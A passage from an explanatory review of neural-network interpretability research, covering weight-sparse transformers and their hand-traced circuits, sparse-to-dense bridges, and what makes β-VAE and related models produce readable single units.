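The new function still favours concentrated features to some extent, since an input of 4 gives 218 and an input of 2 only 15. Some of the gain in readable neurons may therefore reflect a real change in how the model represents features. Elhage and colleagues considered their results moderate evidence for superposition, because performance fell when features were forced onto single neurons and recovered when the model had a way around that constraint. The normalisation may also have helped simply by making the model easier to train, which was their original reason for adding it.

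### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with few connections on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero. Because each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, it is harder for the model to spread a concept over many of them.

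The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it while everything else was held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models with the same overall prediction loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

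The team measured size mainly by counting connections, which favors sparse models. If ten channels feed ten neurons, a dense model has 100 connections, while a sparse model might have ten. The circuits the team worked out by hand are more convincing. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. The second neuron is close to the strict ideal of one unit for one factor, at least in this task. Across all the training data, some nodes in the circuit were monosemantic and others were not.

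Gao and colleagues studied another circuit, which counts nested brackets. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, which is strong evidence that they had understood the mechanism. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar mechanism.

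The team selected these circuits because they looked simple. For more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked beyond selected circuits and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually, unlike in dense models.

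Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. With the total number of weights fixed, sparser models were easier to interpret but worse at prediction. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both, but the team couldn't keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

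They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on predicting colons. Separating features may reduce performance less in image networks. Cirillo and colleagues describe a method that inserts layers of monosemantic channels into an existing network, which then performs about as well as before.

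### What produces the separation

Every method here that gave readable single units has a component that rotating the axes would disrupt. The β-VAE adds separate noise to each unit, and SoLU acts on each neuron's own input. Weight sparsity also depends on the axes, because a neuron that writes to one channel would write to two after a 45-degree rotation, so sparsity gives even the residual stream a privileged basis. Hierarchy distinguishes layers but not the axes within a layer, so the ladder autoencoder gets its preference for single units from the same independent noise as the β-VAE.

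Hierarchy still matters for determining which layer represents a factor. A flat penalty could not have given StyleGAN's users separate control of coarse and fine features. The evidence on whether hierarchy also helps separate factors within a layer comes mostly from Li's comparison, where the ladder without progressive training produced the smaller part of the gain.

Unsupervised methods still relied partly on labels. The β-VAE trained without them, but its designers used labels or visual inspection to choose β, and Li's team needed the true factors to pick its best runs. However, using more labels does not necessarily produce more separation. In a study of face cells in monkeys, Higgins and colleagues trained the β-VAE's encoder as a classifier, and its units matched single cells less well than the full β-VAE's units did. A large face classifier, an ordinary VAE and principal components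 also matched the cells less well, so no single part of the β-VAE's design explained the match. Sheppard's autoencoder penalty, which made units more regular without using labels, also acted through the training objective.

The choice of data may matter as much as any of these. In the images of simple shapes, the factors varied independently and in steps small enough to change few pixels. *Early Visual Concept Learning* (2016), a forerunner of the β-VAE paper, identified this continuity as a condition for disentangling, and Higgins and colleagues found some evidence that sampling the factors more densely helps. Gao and colleagues trained their models partly on ten billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code, hoping to make circuits easier to find in small models, but did not test how much this contributed. Training the same sparse and dense models on ordinary code alone would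 show how much of the difference in circuit size depends on the simpler code.
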